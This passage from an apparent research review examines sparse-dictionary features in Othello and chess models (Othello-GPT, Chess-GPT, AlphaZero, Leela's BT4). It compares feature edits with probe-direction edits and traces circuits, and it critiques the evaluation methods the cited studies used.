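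Singh and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these rules. For each square they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of the two patterns. On the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when the matching pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when the other pattern did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the matching cases and 0.76% of the others. The effect was larger for the matching pattern but far from complete, so the model must have other ways of recognising the same moves.

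One of their checks applies equally to features. Of the four neurons that best matched "the disc on G2 has just flipped", two wrote the new owner of G2 into the residual stream, and the other two did something else related to that square. A tree describes when a unit is on, which can be quite different from what the unit contributes to the model.

Zhang argues that superposition limited the neuron trees to an $R^2$ of about 0.8, and that sparse features remove this limit because their trees exceed an F1 of 0.99. But F1 only measures how well a tree predicts whether a unit is on, while $R^2$ measures how well it predicts the unit's value. For example, if a unit is off half the time and otherwise has a value of 2 or 10 equally often, a tree that always knows whether the unit is on, but not which value it has, gets an F1 of 1 and an $R^2$ of only 0.53. Zhang's trees could also be deeper, had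 twice as many facts to choose from and described a model of a smaller game. The 610 neurons that Lin and colleagues found had already exceeded an F1 of 0.99 without a dictionary. Dictionaries may well give cleaner rules than neurons, but showing this would require testing both in the same network, with the same kind of trees, the same facts and the same score.

### Disc stability

Zhang deliberately left strategy out of the vocabulary because the model had learned from random play. Du and colleagues looked for disc stability, a more strategic variable, but their highest-scoring features may only detect filled corners.

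Corners can't explain all of their results. In one run, a single feature at the fourth layer had an AUROC above 0.8 for stability on 26 squares. Its highest scores, all between 0.83 and 0.85, were for squares along all four edges. A feature that tracked a single corner wouldn't produce this pattern, but one that tracked the move number might. Stable discs stay stable, so they become more common across the board as the game goes on. If the chance that a given edge disc is stable grew with the square of the move number and reached one half at the end of the game, a feature that only tracked the move number would have an AUROC of 0.80.

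Such features are plausible, because Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons" in Othello-GPT that respond more to the stage of the game than to the moves. To separate the explanations, one could score the features only on positions with the same move number and the same corners filled. If a feature still picked out the stable discs, it would be hard to explain as anything other than a stable-disc feature.

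Du and colleagues also claim that autoencoders give more robust insights than linear probes, but their experiments can't establish this. They never trained a probe for stability, so they have no probe results to compare with the autoencoder's for that variable. For disc colour, their maps for the two methods count different things. They also added up ten runs for the dictionaries, which makes stable patterns stand out but hides the differences between runs that a test of robustness would have to measure.

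Du and colleagues' stability results allow a small comparison between two runs with different seeds. Both runs had many matches in the second to fourth layers, but the feature number with the most matches had them in the fourth to sixth layers in the first run and in the third to fifth in the second. Du and colleagues add up the matches for each feature number across layers, although feature 349 of one dictionary normally has no connection with feature 349 of another.

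### Threats, pins and a mirrored knight

Features in chess models can be more surprising, because the players were trying to win and the pieces interact in more ways. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate several features from their Chess-GPT dictionaries. One simply detects that the player to move has a knight on f3. Another responds when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board. A third responds when a player has blocked a diagonal check with a piece, which pins that piece to the king.

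The rook feature doesn't depend on location, so a list of piece-on-square facts could describe it only as a long series of alternatives, one for each pair of squares and each arrangement of empty squares between them. The scores give this reading some support. For the broader property "the player to move can capture the enemy queen", the pooled features had an F1 of 0.62, close to the linear probe's 0.66, and the features from a random network scored 0.00. The best single feature reached 0.48, so the dictionary seems to divide the property among several features, and the rook detector could be one of them.

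The support is weaker for pins. The illustrated feature covers one way a pin can arise, and no single feature was good at detecting pins in general. This kind of pin can also be inferred from the text of the game record. A plus sign marks the check, and the reply can only move the king, capture the attacker or block the line. If the reply contains neither a K for a king move nor an x for a capture, it must be a block, and a block always creates a pin. The feature could therefore be detecting a pattern in the text, plus whatever distinguishes a diagonal check from a straight one.

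Researchers have already probed chess models for pins. Karvonen and colleagues did so, and *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) reports a linear probe that detects pins in a much larger chess transformer. That probe performs well above its level on an untrained model.

Kutasov and Steinberg describe finer distinctions among features for check. For each of the 30 features that Karvonen and colleagues' metrics had rated perfect, they looked at the boards where the feature was most active and noted what the checks had in common. One feature responds to a rook or queen attacking from above the king, another to a rook or queen attacking from the side, and another to knights. Almost all of the 30 features had some exceptions that fitted no pattern.

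These features depend on the plus sign, but the sign doesn't show which piece is attacking. For a knight, the move's text nearly does, since "Nd4+" contains both the N and the sign. A discovered check would be a good test, because the piece that moves is not the one that attacks. The difference between an attack from above and one from the side is harder to explain from the move's text alone, since it depends on where the king is, and the king may have moved many turns earlier.

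Two further examples come from an appendix, where Karvonen and colleagues say they matched features to properties "subjectively", by looking at the games with the highest values. One is an en passant detector. In the game shown in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, it fires twice on the spaces between moves, both times when the player to move could capture en passant. Whether this capture is legal depends on the last move as well as the board, so a probe for pieces on squares would miss it. The concept was already on the researchers' list, so they didn't discover it through the dictionary, and their linear probe detects it too.

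The other is the feature for an enemy knight on e2 or e7, depending on who is to move. The two squares correspond if each player views the board from their own side. Mirroring the board this way goes further than the mine/yours encoding, which relabels the pieces but leaves the squares where they are. Karvonen's earlier probes couldn't have revealed it, because they were fitted separately for White's moves and Black's. If the model does mirror the whole board, a single probe should work for both players once the labels for Black's turns are flipped top to bottom. So far the only evidence is one feature, which Karvonen and colleagues say "may be firing" for this reason.

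### What the features add to the probes

The table groups the main findings by how they relate to earlier probes and gives the most likely way each could be an artifact of the method.

| Finding | Relation to probes | How the method could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Square not yet played | confirms them | The vocabulary has no word for "empty" |
| Opponent's disc on square 8 | confirms them | A balanced sample raises the F1 |
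| En passant available | confirms a probe | Best match among thousands of features for a listed property |
| Two squares both unplayed, or edges full | combines known facts | The sparsity penalty favours joint features |
| Check from one direction | combines known facts | Last move's piece letter and the plus sign |
| Pin after a blocked check | combines known facts | A pattern in the notation |
| Rook threatens queen anywhere | combines known facts | Examples only from high feature values |
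| Endgame | no earlier probe | A count of moves |
| Disc stability | no earlier probe | Filled corners or a count of moves |
| Mirrored knight | no earlier probe | A few examples chosen by eye |

The confirmations are the most secure, and they show that some dictionary features correspond to facts that people recognise. The combinations are harder to judge. Computing conjunctions should help a network predict legal moves, and the neurons found by Lin and colleagues show that Othello-GPT computes them. But a dictionary can also create a conjunction that the network never uses, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one joint feature than for two separate ones. Finding the same rule in a neuron, or in a dictionary with a different penalty, would make it less likely that the dictionary created the rule.

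Among the variables without an earlier probe, the endgame detector is probably real but adds little, because researchers had already found clock neurons that track the stage of the game. The evidence for stability lacks controls that would distinguish it from simpler facts. The mirrored board is the most promising because it would change how researchers label chess positions in general, as the mine/yours encoding did for Othello.

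The category shrinks whenever someone thinks of a new probe. Cao and colleagues recently trained linear probes to tell whether the move just played was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one, and the probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. It was harder to sort moves into four classes: legal, played on an occupied square, trapping nothing, and available only to the opponent. Accuracy on that task was 78%. The labels came directly from the rules of the game, not from any dictionary feature.

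A commenter on Kutasov and Steinberg's post proposed a way to combine the two methods. A language model would look at the positions where a feature is most active and write a program for the property they seem to share. The program would label thousands of new positions, and researchers would train a linear probe on those labels. They would then give the language model the positions where the probe and the feature disagreed, so that it could write a better description. The commenter expected that with current autoencoders the descriptions would either become very long or miss many cases where the property holds.

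## Changing features and tracing circuits

A rule that predicts when a feature is on doesn't show that the network uses the feature. For example, Cao and colleagues recently built a detector for illegal moves that measures how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. It reached an AUROC of about 0.68 on the residual stream and about 0.75 on the feature values of a gated autoencoder, the best of eight designs. The features therefore carry information about legality, but Cao and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether Othello-GPT uses it.

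Researchers can change a feature while the model runs to see whether the predicted moves change. They can also follow the network's weights backwards to see which earlier features produce a given feature.

### How an intervention works

The model first runs normally up to a chosen layer, where the encoder turns the activation into feature values. The researcher then replaces one of these values, $f_i(x)$, with a new value $v$. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the altered list, and the remaining layers run on the result. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the reconstruction changes by

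$$\hat{x}' - \hat{x} = (v - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Setting a feature with the value 3 to zero subtracts three times its direction, while setting a feature that is already off to zero does nothing. The reconstruction differs slightly from the original activation, so the right baseline is the model running with the unedited reconstruction. Alternatively, the researcher can add the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation, which keeps the reconstruction error out of the experiment.

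The natural comparison is with Nanda and colleagues, whose edits along probe directions have a similar form:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They made this change at every layer in 1,000 test positions. For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missing as an error. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors on average, even fewer than flipping one. Subtracting the direction for "just flipped" worked less well, leaving 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without an edit.

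A probe edit adds the same direction in every position, while setting a feature to zero removes only what the dictionary has detected in the current position. When features represent groups of squares, editing one square at a time can be awkward, even if the dictionary preserves the whole board. In the two-square example, when both discs are present, only the pair feature is on, so zeroing it erases both discs. To erase only disc A, the researcher would also have to switch on the feature for "B only".

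### Six edits in one game

Zhang tested some of the features with clear rules in the 6×6 Othello model by changing their values during play. All six experiments use the same 32-move game. Layers in the table are numbered from 1, and squares from 0 to 35.

| Edit | Dictionary and layer | Probability measured | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "current move is 32" with "current move is 18" | transcoder, 1 | Move legal only after 18 | 0.05% | 14.1% | none given |
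| Zero nine features about the opponent's disc on square 8 | transcoder, 5 | Newly legal move | 0.02% | 7.37% | 0.02% |
| Zero "square 19 not yet played" | transcoder, 1 | Move to 19 | 40.5% | 21.4% or 8.5% | none given |
| Zero a rule about past moves, discs and flips | transcoder, 2 | All legal moves | 75.1% | 91.4% | none given |
| Zero "square 16 not yet played" | autoencoder, 3 | Move to 16 | varies | over 90% lower at all 14 steps | none given |
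| Zero ten features about the opponent's disc on square 20 | autoencoder, 5 | Four newly legal moves | 20.0% | 34.1% | 20.4% |

The first experiment gave the cleanest result. Black had just played on square 32, and Zhang swapped the values of two features so that the dictionary represented a move to square 18 instead. The combined probability of the two replies that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one that is legal only after 18 rose to 14.1%. The training games were random, so a perfect model would give every legal move the same probability. Replaying the game shows that White would have seven legal replies after 18, so each should get 14.3%, almost exactly the edited model's figure. The model's probabilities aren't always this even. Before the edit, the two replies to 32 should have had 25% between them but had only 12.7%. The edit is also close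 to giving the model a different last move, so the result provides little evidence about how the model tracks the rest of the board.

The second experiment is a better test of board state, and its result is mixed. Square 8 held an opponent's disc. If that disc had belonged to the player to move, square 6 would have become legal and squares 2 and 3 illegal. Replaying the game gives eight legal moves on the altered board, so a perfect edit would raise the probability of square 6 to 12.5% and lower squares 2 and 3 to zero. Zeroing the nine features raised square 6 to 7.37% but lowered squares 2 and 3 only from 25.7% to 21.8%. Zeroing just three of the nine lowered squares 2 and 3 further, to 17.5%, but raised square 6 only to 5.55%. The edited model's predictions therefore did not consistently match either player owning the disc.

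One likely reason is that a transcoder edit changes only what one MLP adds to the residual stream, so whatever earlier layers wrote about square 8 is still there. When Zhang made the same kind of edit at the third and fourth layers, the probability of square 6 stayed below 0.1%. Zhang suggests that later layers restore the missing information, or that other features in those layers make up for it. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed, and offered similar explanations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the board representation in Othello-GPT to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. Controlling the representation may require edits at several layers, even if reading one layer may be enough to recover the board.

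The sixth experiment's baseline is puzzling. The four moves it measures are illegal on the real board, yet their total probability was 20% before the edit, even though about 99.6% of the model's top-ranked moves are legal. The total after the edit was 34.1%, which is fairly close to the 40% expected on the altered board, but more than half of it was there before the edit. A second check, on square 14, is more convincing because the probability of the newly legal moves rose from 1.1% to 21.8%.

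The third and fourth experiments both use the position after the third move, where the model is unusually inaccurate and gives 19.6% of its probability to square 7, which is already occupied. Zeroing the second-layer feature cuts this to 6.2%, so the feature affects the output, but this doesn't show that the feature's complicated rule, which needs a tree eight questions deep, describes that effect. In the third experiment, Zhang writes that the probability of playing square 19 falls from 40.5% to 21.4% when the feature for that square is zeroed once, but the summary table gives 8.5%. The lower figure may come from zeroing the feature at every move up to that point, but Zhang doesn't explain the difference.

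Two of the experiments include a control that zeroes a single unrelated feature. Those features must have been active, because zeroing them changed the probabilities slightly. But zeroing one feature is a weak control for zeroing nine or ten, since zeroing more features usually changes the activation more. A better control would zero the same number of unrelated features with similar values.

Zhang presents the experiments as case studies because each feature is active in only a small share of positions and has to be checked individually. The experiments are good evidence that some features can change the predicted moves in the way their rules suggest. They can't show how often this happens, because they use hand-picked features and one game. The results also apply to the network with the dictionary in place, which may compute its moves slightly differently from the original.

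### Tracing a feature back to the moves

He and colleagues used dictionaries to trace how a network computes the board state. Their Othello model plays on the full board but is smaller than the original, with 6 layers and a width of 128. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on the model's input embedding and on the output of every attention layer and MLP. They chose these activations because they add up to the residual stream, so any layer's input can be split into contributions from earlier features.

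The kinds of feature they found follow a plausible order of computation:

| Where | What the features respond to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly layer 1 | The current move, sometimes with the direction of a flip | The current move is g3 |
| Layers 2 to 5 | Who owns a disc | f1 holds an opponent's disc |
| Attention in layer 6 | Empty squares | c3 is empty |
| MLP in layer 6 | Legal moves | b3 is legal |

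He and colleagues named the features by summarising the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, in which each was most active.

To trace an attention feature, they split its value into contributions from earlier features. Suppose an earlier feature $k$ has the value $f_k$ at move $j$. Through attention head $h$, it contributes the following amount to feature $Y$ at move $i$:

$$A^h_{ij}\, f_k \left(e_Y^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, d_k\right)$$

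$A^h_{ij}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to move $j$, the two $W$ matrices determine what the head copies from that move, and $e_Y$ is the encoder's direction for feature $Y$. If the attention share is 0.5, the earlier feature's value is 2 and the term in brackets is 0.8, the contribution is 0.8. The contributions and a constant add up to the feature's value before the ReLU, apart from reconstruction error. The calculation holds fixed the attention shares and the scaling factor that the network applies before each layer.

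It therefore doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular move. To explain this, He and colleagues split each pre-softmax attention score into contributions from pairs of features, with one feature from each of the two moves. In a second-layer head that attends to the opponent's moves, the most important pairs combined information about which colour had made each move. This method explains individual scores but not how softmax weighs them against one another.

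An MLP is harder to trace because its neurons are nonlinear. Many common activation functions have the form $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ acts as a gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues keep every gate at the value it has in the real position, which makes the rest of the calculation linear:

$$\text{ADC}_k = e_Y^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x) \odot W_{\text{in}} f_k d_k\right)$$

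ADC stands for approximate direct contribution, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Suppose feature A adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and feature B subtracts 1. The neuron is active, so they contribute 3 and −1 to its output. If B subtracts 4 instead, the neuron switches off and both contributions are zero, even though B turned it off. The method therefore tends to miss features that work by suppressing neurons.

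He and colleagues compared this approximation with removing earlier features one at a time and rerunning the MLP. For 180 MLP features, they listed the five most important earlier features by each method. The average overlap was 0.68, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four features have an overlap of 0.67, so the methods mostly agreed. This comparison tests the approximation for one MLP at a time, not whether a whole circuit affects the model's moves.

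One of their circuits runs from the moves to a flipped disc. White had a disc on d2, Black had one on c3, and White then played b4, which trapped c3 on the diagonal:

1. Attention heads in the first layer bring the three moves together at the current position. They mark d2 as "mine", c3 as "theirs" and b4 as the move just played.
2. The second layer's MLP combines the three facts like an AND gate and activates a feature for c3 being "mine".
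3. A third-layer attention feature combines this update with older information about nearby squares. One head copies what the network recorded at White's earlier move, when "mine" also meant White. Another retrieves what it recorded at Black's move, and discs that were "mine" there count as "theirs" now.

The third step explains how the network can keep the mine/yours encoding even though the labels swap after every move. A linear probe can show that both labels are present, but not how the network converts one into the other.

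The circuit described in these steps is incomplete, since its three main contributors account for only a small part of the third-layer feature's value. He and colleagues say that most of the other contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning. They describe the circuits as individual cases, not as a general account of the model.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) raised a more basic concern, which He and colleagues had partly acknowledged, that too many features were active at once. Each dictionary had about 60 to 100 active features on average, although the activations have only 128 dimensions. About three quarters of the features never activated, so those active at once were a large share of the remaining 250 or so. In the experience of Anthropic's researchers, features in such dense dictionaries tend to respond to several unrelated things when weakly active. The reconstruction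 was nearly perfect, but so many active features could achieve that without each having a clear meaning. Anthropic suggested repeating the work with sparser dictionaries and checking whether the circuits predict what happens when researchers remove features.

A later online post applied a less compute-intensive version of the method to a 6×6 Othello model with three layers and about 600,000 parameters. Its author measured how strongly one feature could affect another from the weights alone, for example by multiplying the first feature's decoder direction by the second's encoder direction. This produces one map of possible connections for the whole model, without tracing each position separately.

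The author followed the map back from the prediction of A1. One feature responded when A1 was empty, A2 was "theirs" and A3 was "mine", one of the patterns that make the move legal. Another responded to the corresponding pattern along the other edge. Both fed into a feature that was active whenever A1 was a legal move.

Another feature in the last layer was also on when A1 was legal, except before the final move of the game, but it lowered the probability of A1. The author guessed that it helps spread probability evenly when many moves are legal. A decision tree might describe this feature quite accurately as "A1 is legal", but that description would suggest that zeroing the feature makes A1 less likely, when it should make A1 more likely. The post doesn't test this with an intervention. Weights also can't show which connections matter in actual games, because two strongly connected features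 may rarely be on in the same game.

### Editing by feature and by probe

Zhang argues that editing features gives finer control than editing along probe directions, because each feature corresponds to a narrower rule. But each of Zhang's two edits needed nine or ten features to change the owner of one disc, and the better-documented edit left the old moves almost as likely as before. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner with one probe direction and left almost no errors. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Nanda and colleagues edited every layer of a different model and averaged over 1,000 positions.

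Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) made the comparison within one network in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer chess model, which used one token for each square name, on 94 million Lichess games. For each layer, they also trained a gated autoencoder with 12,288 features. In each test, they tried to remove the piece on the model's top-ranked square, then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece.

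| Edit | Legal probability on the altered board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Along the linear probe's direction | 88.8% |
| Along either direction based on the autoencoder | about 41% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. The model gives its favourite move about 60% of its probability on average, so removing the piece that makes that move leaves most of the probability on illegal moves and about 41% on other moves. The autoencoder edits improved on this by a statistically significant but negligible amount. A score of 41% therefore means that the edits had almost no effect, not that they worked 41% of the time.

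Random vectors of the same length as the probe edits also had little effect, leaving the model's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases. The probe edits changed it in nearly all cases, so the direction of the change matters, not only its size.

However, the autoencoder edits did not change individual features. For one version, Davis and colleagues trained a linear probe on the feature values and used the decoder to turn its weights into a single direction. For the other, they used the difference between the average feature values with and without the piece. Neither version takes into account which features are on in the current position, so both can subtract features that are off. Since all edits have a fixed length relative to the activation, irrelevant features could take up much of that length. The result is strong evidence against these two ways of building a direction, but it is less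 informative about the kind of intervention Zhang used.

The dictionaries may also have lost too much of the board, although Davis and colleagues think the main problem is that nothing in the autoencoder's training favors features that match chess concepts. Their probes on feature values read the board no better than a linear probe on the third layer. An earlier version of the article reports that the feature probes got at most 88% of squares right, compared with 95% for the best linear probe and 78% for a probe on the input embeddings alone. It also reports an average of only 14 active features, although a chess position can have up to 32 pieces. Some of the information was therefore missing, or at least no longer linear, before any editing.

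The probe's 88.8% also needs some caution, because an edit could score well without changing the model's record of the board. The edit removes the piece that the model was most likely to move, so merely suppressing the name of that piece's square would leave almost all the remaining probability on legal moves. Zhang's measure avoids this problem because it is based on moves that become legal only after the edit.

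An example from Davis and colleagues is harder to explain by suppression. After White's pawn moves to e4 and Black's to d5, the model gives a 75.8% probability to White capturing on d5. They edited only Black's pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5, so that White's e4 pawn was blocked and had nothing to capture. The model then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

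A successful edit doesn't prove that the model uses exactly the direction that was edited. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of Othello variants with different rules. Probe directions from one variant changed boards in another almost as well as the correct directions did, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. A dictionary feature could likewise work because it partly overlaps with the right direction.

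### What a fair comparison would require

The missing experiment would compare edits to individual features with edits to probe directions in the same model, at the same layers and positions. Feature edits could be added to the comparison in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026). That paper tests methods that differ only in how they produce the new activation: the smallest change that gives the desired linear-probe output, repeated small steps guided by a nonlinear probe, and a network that predicts the activation directly from the desired state. It also includes a control that replaces the activation with the average of the ten nearest training examples, and this control never produced a successful edit in Othello.

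The features would have to be chosen by a fixed rule applied to separate games. One option is to use Karvonen and colleagues' lists of features with a precision of at least 0.95. For each target board, the method should be able to switch features on as well as off, since changing one disc may require replacing one group feature with another. Both methods rely on labels here, either to train the probe or to choose the features.

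Each method also needs its own edit strength, chosen on positions not used in the test. Davis and colleagues used one relative strength for all their edits, which may have suited the probe better. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) found that the strength should fall exponentially with input length to keep the chess model's output valid. A fixed strength could therefore favour one method in openings and another later in the game.

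The score should cover moves that become legal, moves that become illegal and moves whose legality should stay the same. Zhang's second experiment looks good on moves that become legal but poor on moves that become illegal. Reading the edited board with a linear probe would be a less neutral measure, because an edit along the probe's direction is almost certain to change its reading. The predicted moves don't favour either method in this way, and the rules of the game determine which are correct.

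## Dictionaries in chess engines that see the board

Chess-GPT has to infer the board from the text of a game, so a feature that tracks a knight on f3 is evidence that the network computed the knight's position. The network in a chess engine receives the board as its input, so a feature for the same knight may be little more than a copy of one input number, and it would be easy to score well on the piece-on-square metrics of Karvonen and colleagues. Dictionaries for engines are interesting mainly for features the input doesn't encode directly, such as threats, plans and judgements about who is winning.

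### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had already found some of this with supervised probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its input is a stack of 8×8 grids, twelve of which mark the current pieces, six for the player to move and six for the opponent. When Black is to move, the program first rotates the board. The input therefore already has the mine/yours encoding and the change of viewpoint that one Chess-GPT feature suggested.

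McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 functions for concepts such as forks, pins and pawn structure, and took other concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They tested each concept by training linear probes on up to 100,000 positions, with a penalty that made each probe use only a small part of the 16,384 activations in a layer.

Every concept on these lists is a function of the board, so a network can't add information about it but can make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw input as a control. A probe could read the number of pieces from the input and from every layer, even in an untrained network, so that result isn't evidence of anything AlphaZero learned. Checks and possible queen captures became easier to read over the first layers of the trained network, which suggests that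 those layers compute them.

One probe detected whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Its accuracy rose throughout the network, which is evidence that the network computes at least one move ahead without any search. Another probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position and explained more than 75% of the score's variance after ten layers. But some concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, were easiest to read in the early layers and much harder later, so a dictionary trained on a single late layer could miss them.

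McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probes' predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search follows such exchanges to the end, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them, while AlphaZero's network does.

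McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational. Changing the board is a clumsy way to test whether the network uses a concept, because one edit can change two concepts at once. For example, if a queen can be captured but is shielding its own king, moving it to safety would also put the king in check. They mention editing the activations instead, with the risk of putting the network in a state that never occurs in play.

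### Splitting a whole engine into features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such edits made with dictionary features. This is a different group from the one that studied rules in Othello neurons. They used BT4, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's training method. BT4 has 15 layers and a width of 1,024. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

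BT4 has one token for each of the 64 squares, and the same dictionary applies to every square, so one feature can mark enemy knights on any square. Twelve features would be enough to represent all the piece locations, compared with 768 in a model that represents the whole board in one activation.

Lin and colleagues trained a TopK transcoder for each MLP to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on each square.

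An MLP works on one square at a time, and information moves between squares only through attention. Lin and colleagues therefore also replaced each attention layer with a sparse version. An ordinary attention head copies a whole list of numbers from one square to another. Each feature of the sparse version copies just one number, and its value on square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

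Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that square $i$ gives to square $j$, and $w \cdot x_j$ is the number read from square $j$. If h7 gives d3 a share of 0.6 and the number read from d3 is 5, d3 contributes 3 to the feature on h7. These contributions show which squares the information came from. Each layer again has 16,384 features, with 30 active on each square.

The training data was 800 million tokens, or 12.5 million positions. The replacements explain more than 60% of the variance in the output of every layer they stand in for, with the lowest values for attention in the middle layers. The features therefore don't capture a sizeable part of what those layers compute.

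### Rules checked square by square

To interpret a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active and wrote a rule by hand, such as "an enemy piece that my pawn can capture". A program then compared the rule with the feature square by square, counting the feature as active where its value exceeded 10% of its maximum. The table gives some of the results, with layers counted from 1.

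| Squares the rule describes | Replaced part and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | MLP, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that my pawn can capture | MLP, 7 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square my bishop can reach | attention, 9 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Same colour as my king's square | attention, 8 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Target of a mate-in-one threat by the enemy queen | MLP, 2 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
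| Square where my queen or rook can give check | MLP, 14 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Destination of the network's top move | MLP, 15 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Starting square of the network's top move | MLP, 15 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The perfect score for the opponent's knight is the least informative, because the input already marks enemy knights. The feature for pawn captures is better evidence, because the network has to combine the locations of two pieces with how pawns capture. The last two rows compare features with the network's prediction instead of the board. They show that the last layer marks the move about to be played, which it has to do in some form.

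The feature for mate threats scores low, with 10% recall and 67% precision. If 1,000 squares were targets of such threats, it would fire on 100 of them and on about 49 other squares. Mate threats are rare, so this precision is still far above what a random feature would reach.

Lin and colleagues suggest that recall is low because of feature splitting, where each feature covers a narrower pattern than the rule. This feature might respond only to threats along the back rank, for example, while other features cover the rest. Two other explanations are possible. Only 30 features can be active for a square, so stronger ones may displace this one. The feature also comes from the second layer, and in AlphaZero mate threats kept getting easier to decode throughout the network, so an early feature might respond only to the simplest threats.

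A score that combines features, like Karvonen and colleagues' board reconstruction, would help decide between these, but Lin and colleagues scored features only one at a time.

The recall figures may also be too high. Lin and colleagues computed both scores from samples of up to 1,000 firings per feature. If the samples came only from positions where the feature fired somewhere, threats in all other positions wouldn't count as misses.

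Lin and colleagues describe the check feature in the table as marking squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate, but the program tested only for check. Every checkmate is a check, so the feature's precision as a checkmate detector is at most 64.5%, and probably much lower.

The table in the paper covers 21 features, and the dictionaries have about 490,000. Ratings by three chess players give a somewhat broader picture. Without knowing which type of unit they were looking at, the players scored how consistently it responded to one thing and how complex that thing was, from 1 to 5:

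| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The features were much more consistent than the neurons. The attention features might have scored even higher if the players had seen which squares the information came from, but Lin and colleagues hid this to keep the comparison blind. The complexity ratings are modest, so many of the consistent features probably track fairly simple things. For example, a feature for "my pawn" would get a 5 for consistency even though the network didn't have to compute it.

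*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a less selective sample. The researchers trained a transcoder on two layers of Maia-3, a network that takes the board as input and predicts human moves, and described the first 20 features of each layer. The order of the features is arbitrary, so taking the first 20 didn't favor the best ones. Six were not interpretable and a seventh was only partly interpretable. The others included features for an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank and for squares from which a knight can give check. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they didn't check the descriptions against the board.

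### A checkmate the engine nearly missed

Lin and colleagues' main case study is a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). A white bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and the rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 solves nearly all mate-in-one puzzles, but it gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives fxg7+, in which a pawn captures the knight.

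To find out why, they steered individual features by changing a feature's contribution to the residual stream and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Some edits zeroed a feature, and stronger ones subtracted its contribution twice.

| Change | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's signal from d3 to h7 in three attention features | 23.4% |
| Subtract the same three features twice | 0.7% |
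| Copy "covered by the enemy rook" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Take White's g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |
| Zero the "my pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |

The rook edit is the most convincing test of a computed concept. The feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. If the rook covered h7, it could capture the queen there and there would be no mate. Switching the feature on at h7 should therefore make the queen move less attractive, and it did. The edit also turned off several later features for queen attacks on h7.

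The evidence about the bishop is weaker. Blocking its signal in the three features lowered the probability by only about five points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to other features in other layers carrying the same information, and the three features write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97. Subtracting them twice nearly eliminates the move, but this reverses the signal rather than removing it, and may put the network in a state that no real board produces. Subtracting unrelated features of the same size would have shown how much of the drop is specific to the bishop.

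The g2 pawn has no part in the checkmate, yet taking it off the board raises the probability of Qxh7+ to 91.7%. Zeroing the "my pawn" feature has almost the same effect, so the feature controls what the network computes about that pawn. But the feature is in the first layer and tracks something in the input, so zeroing it is close to changing the input.

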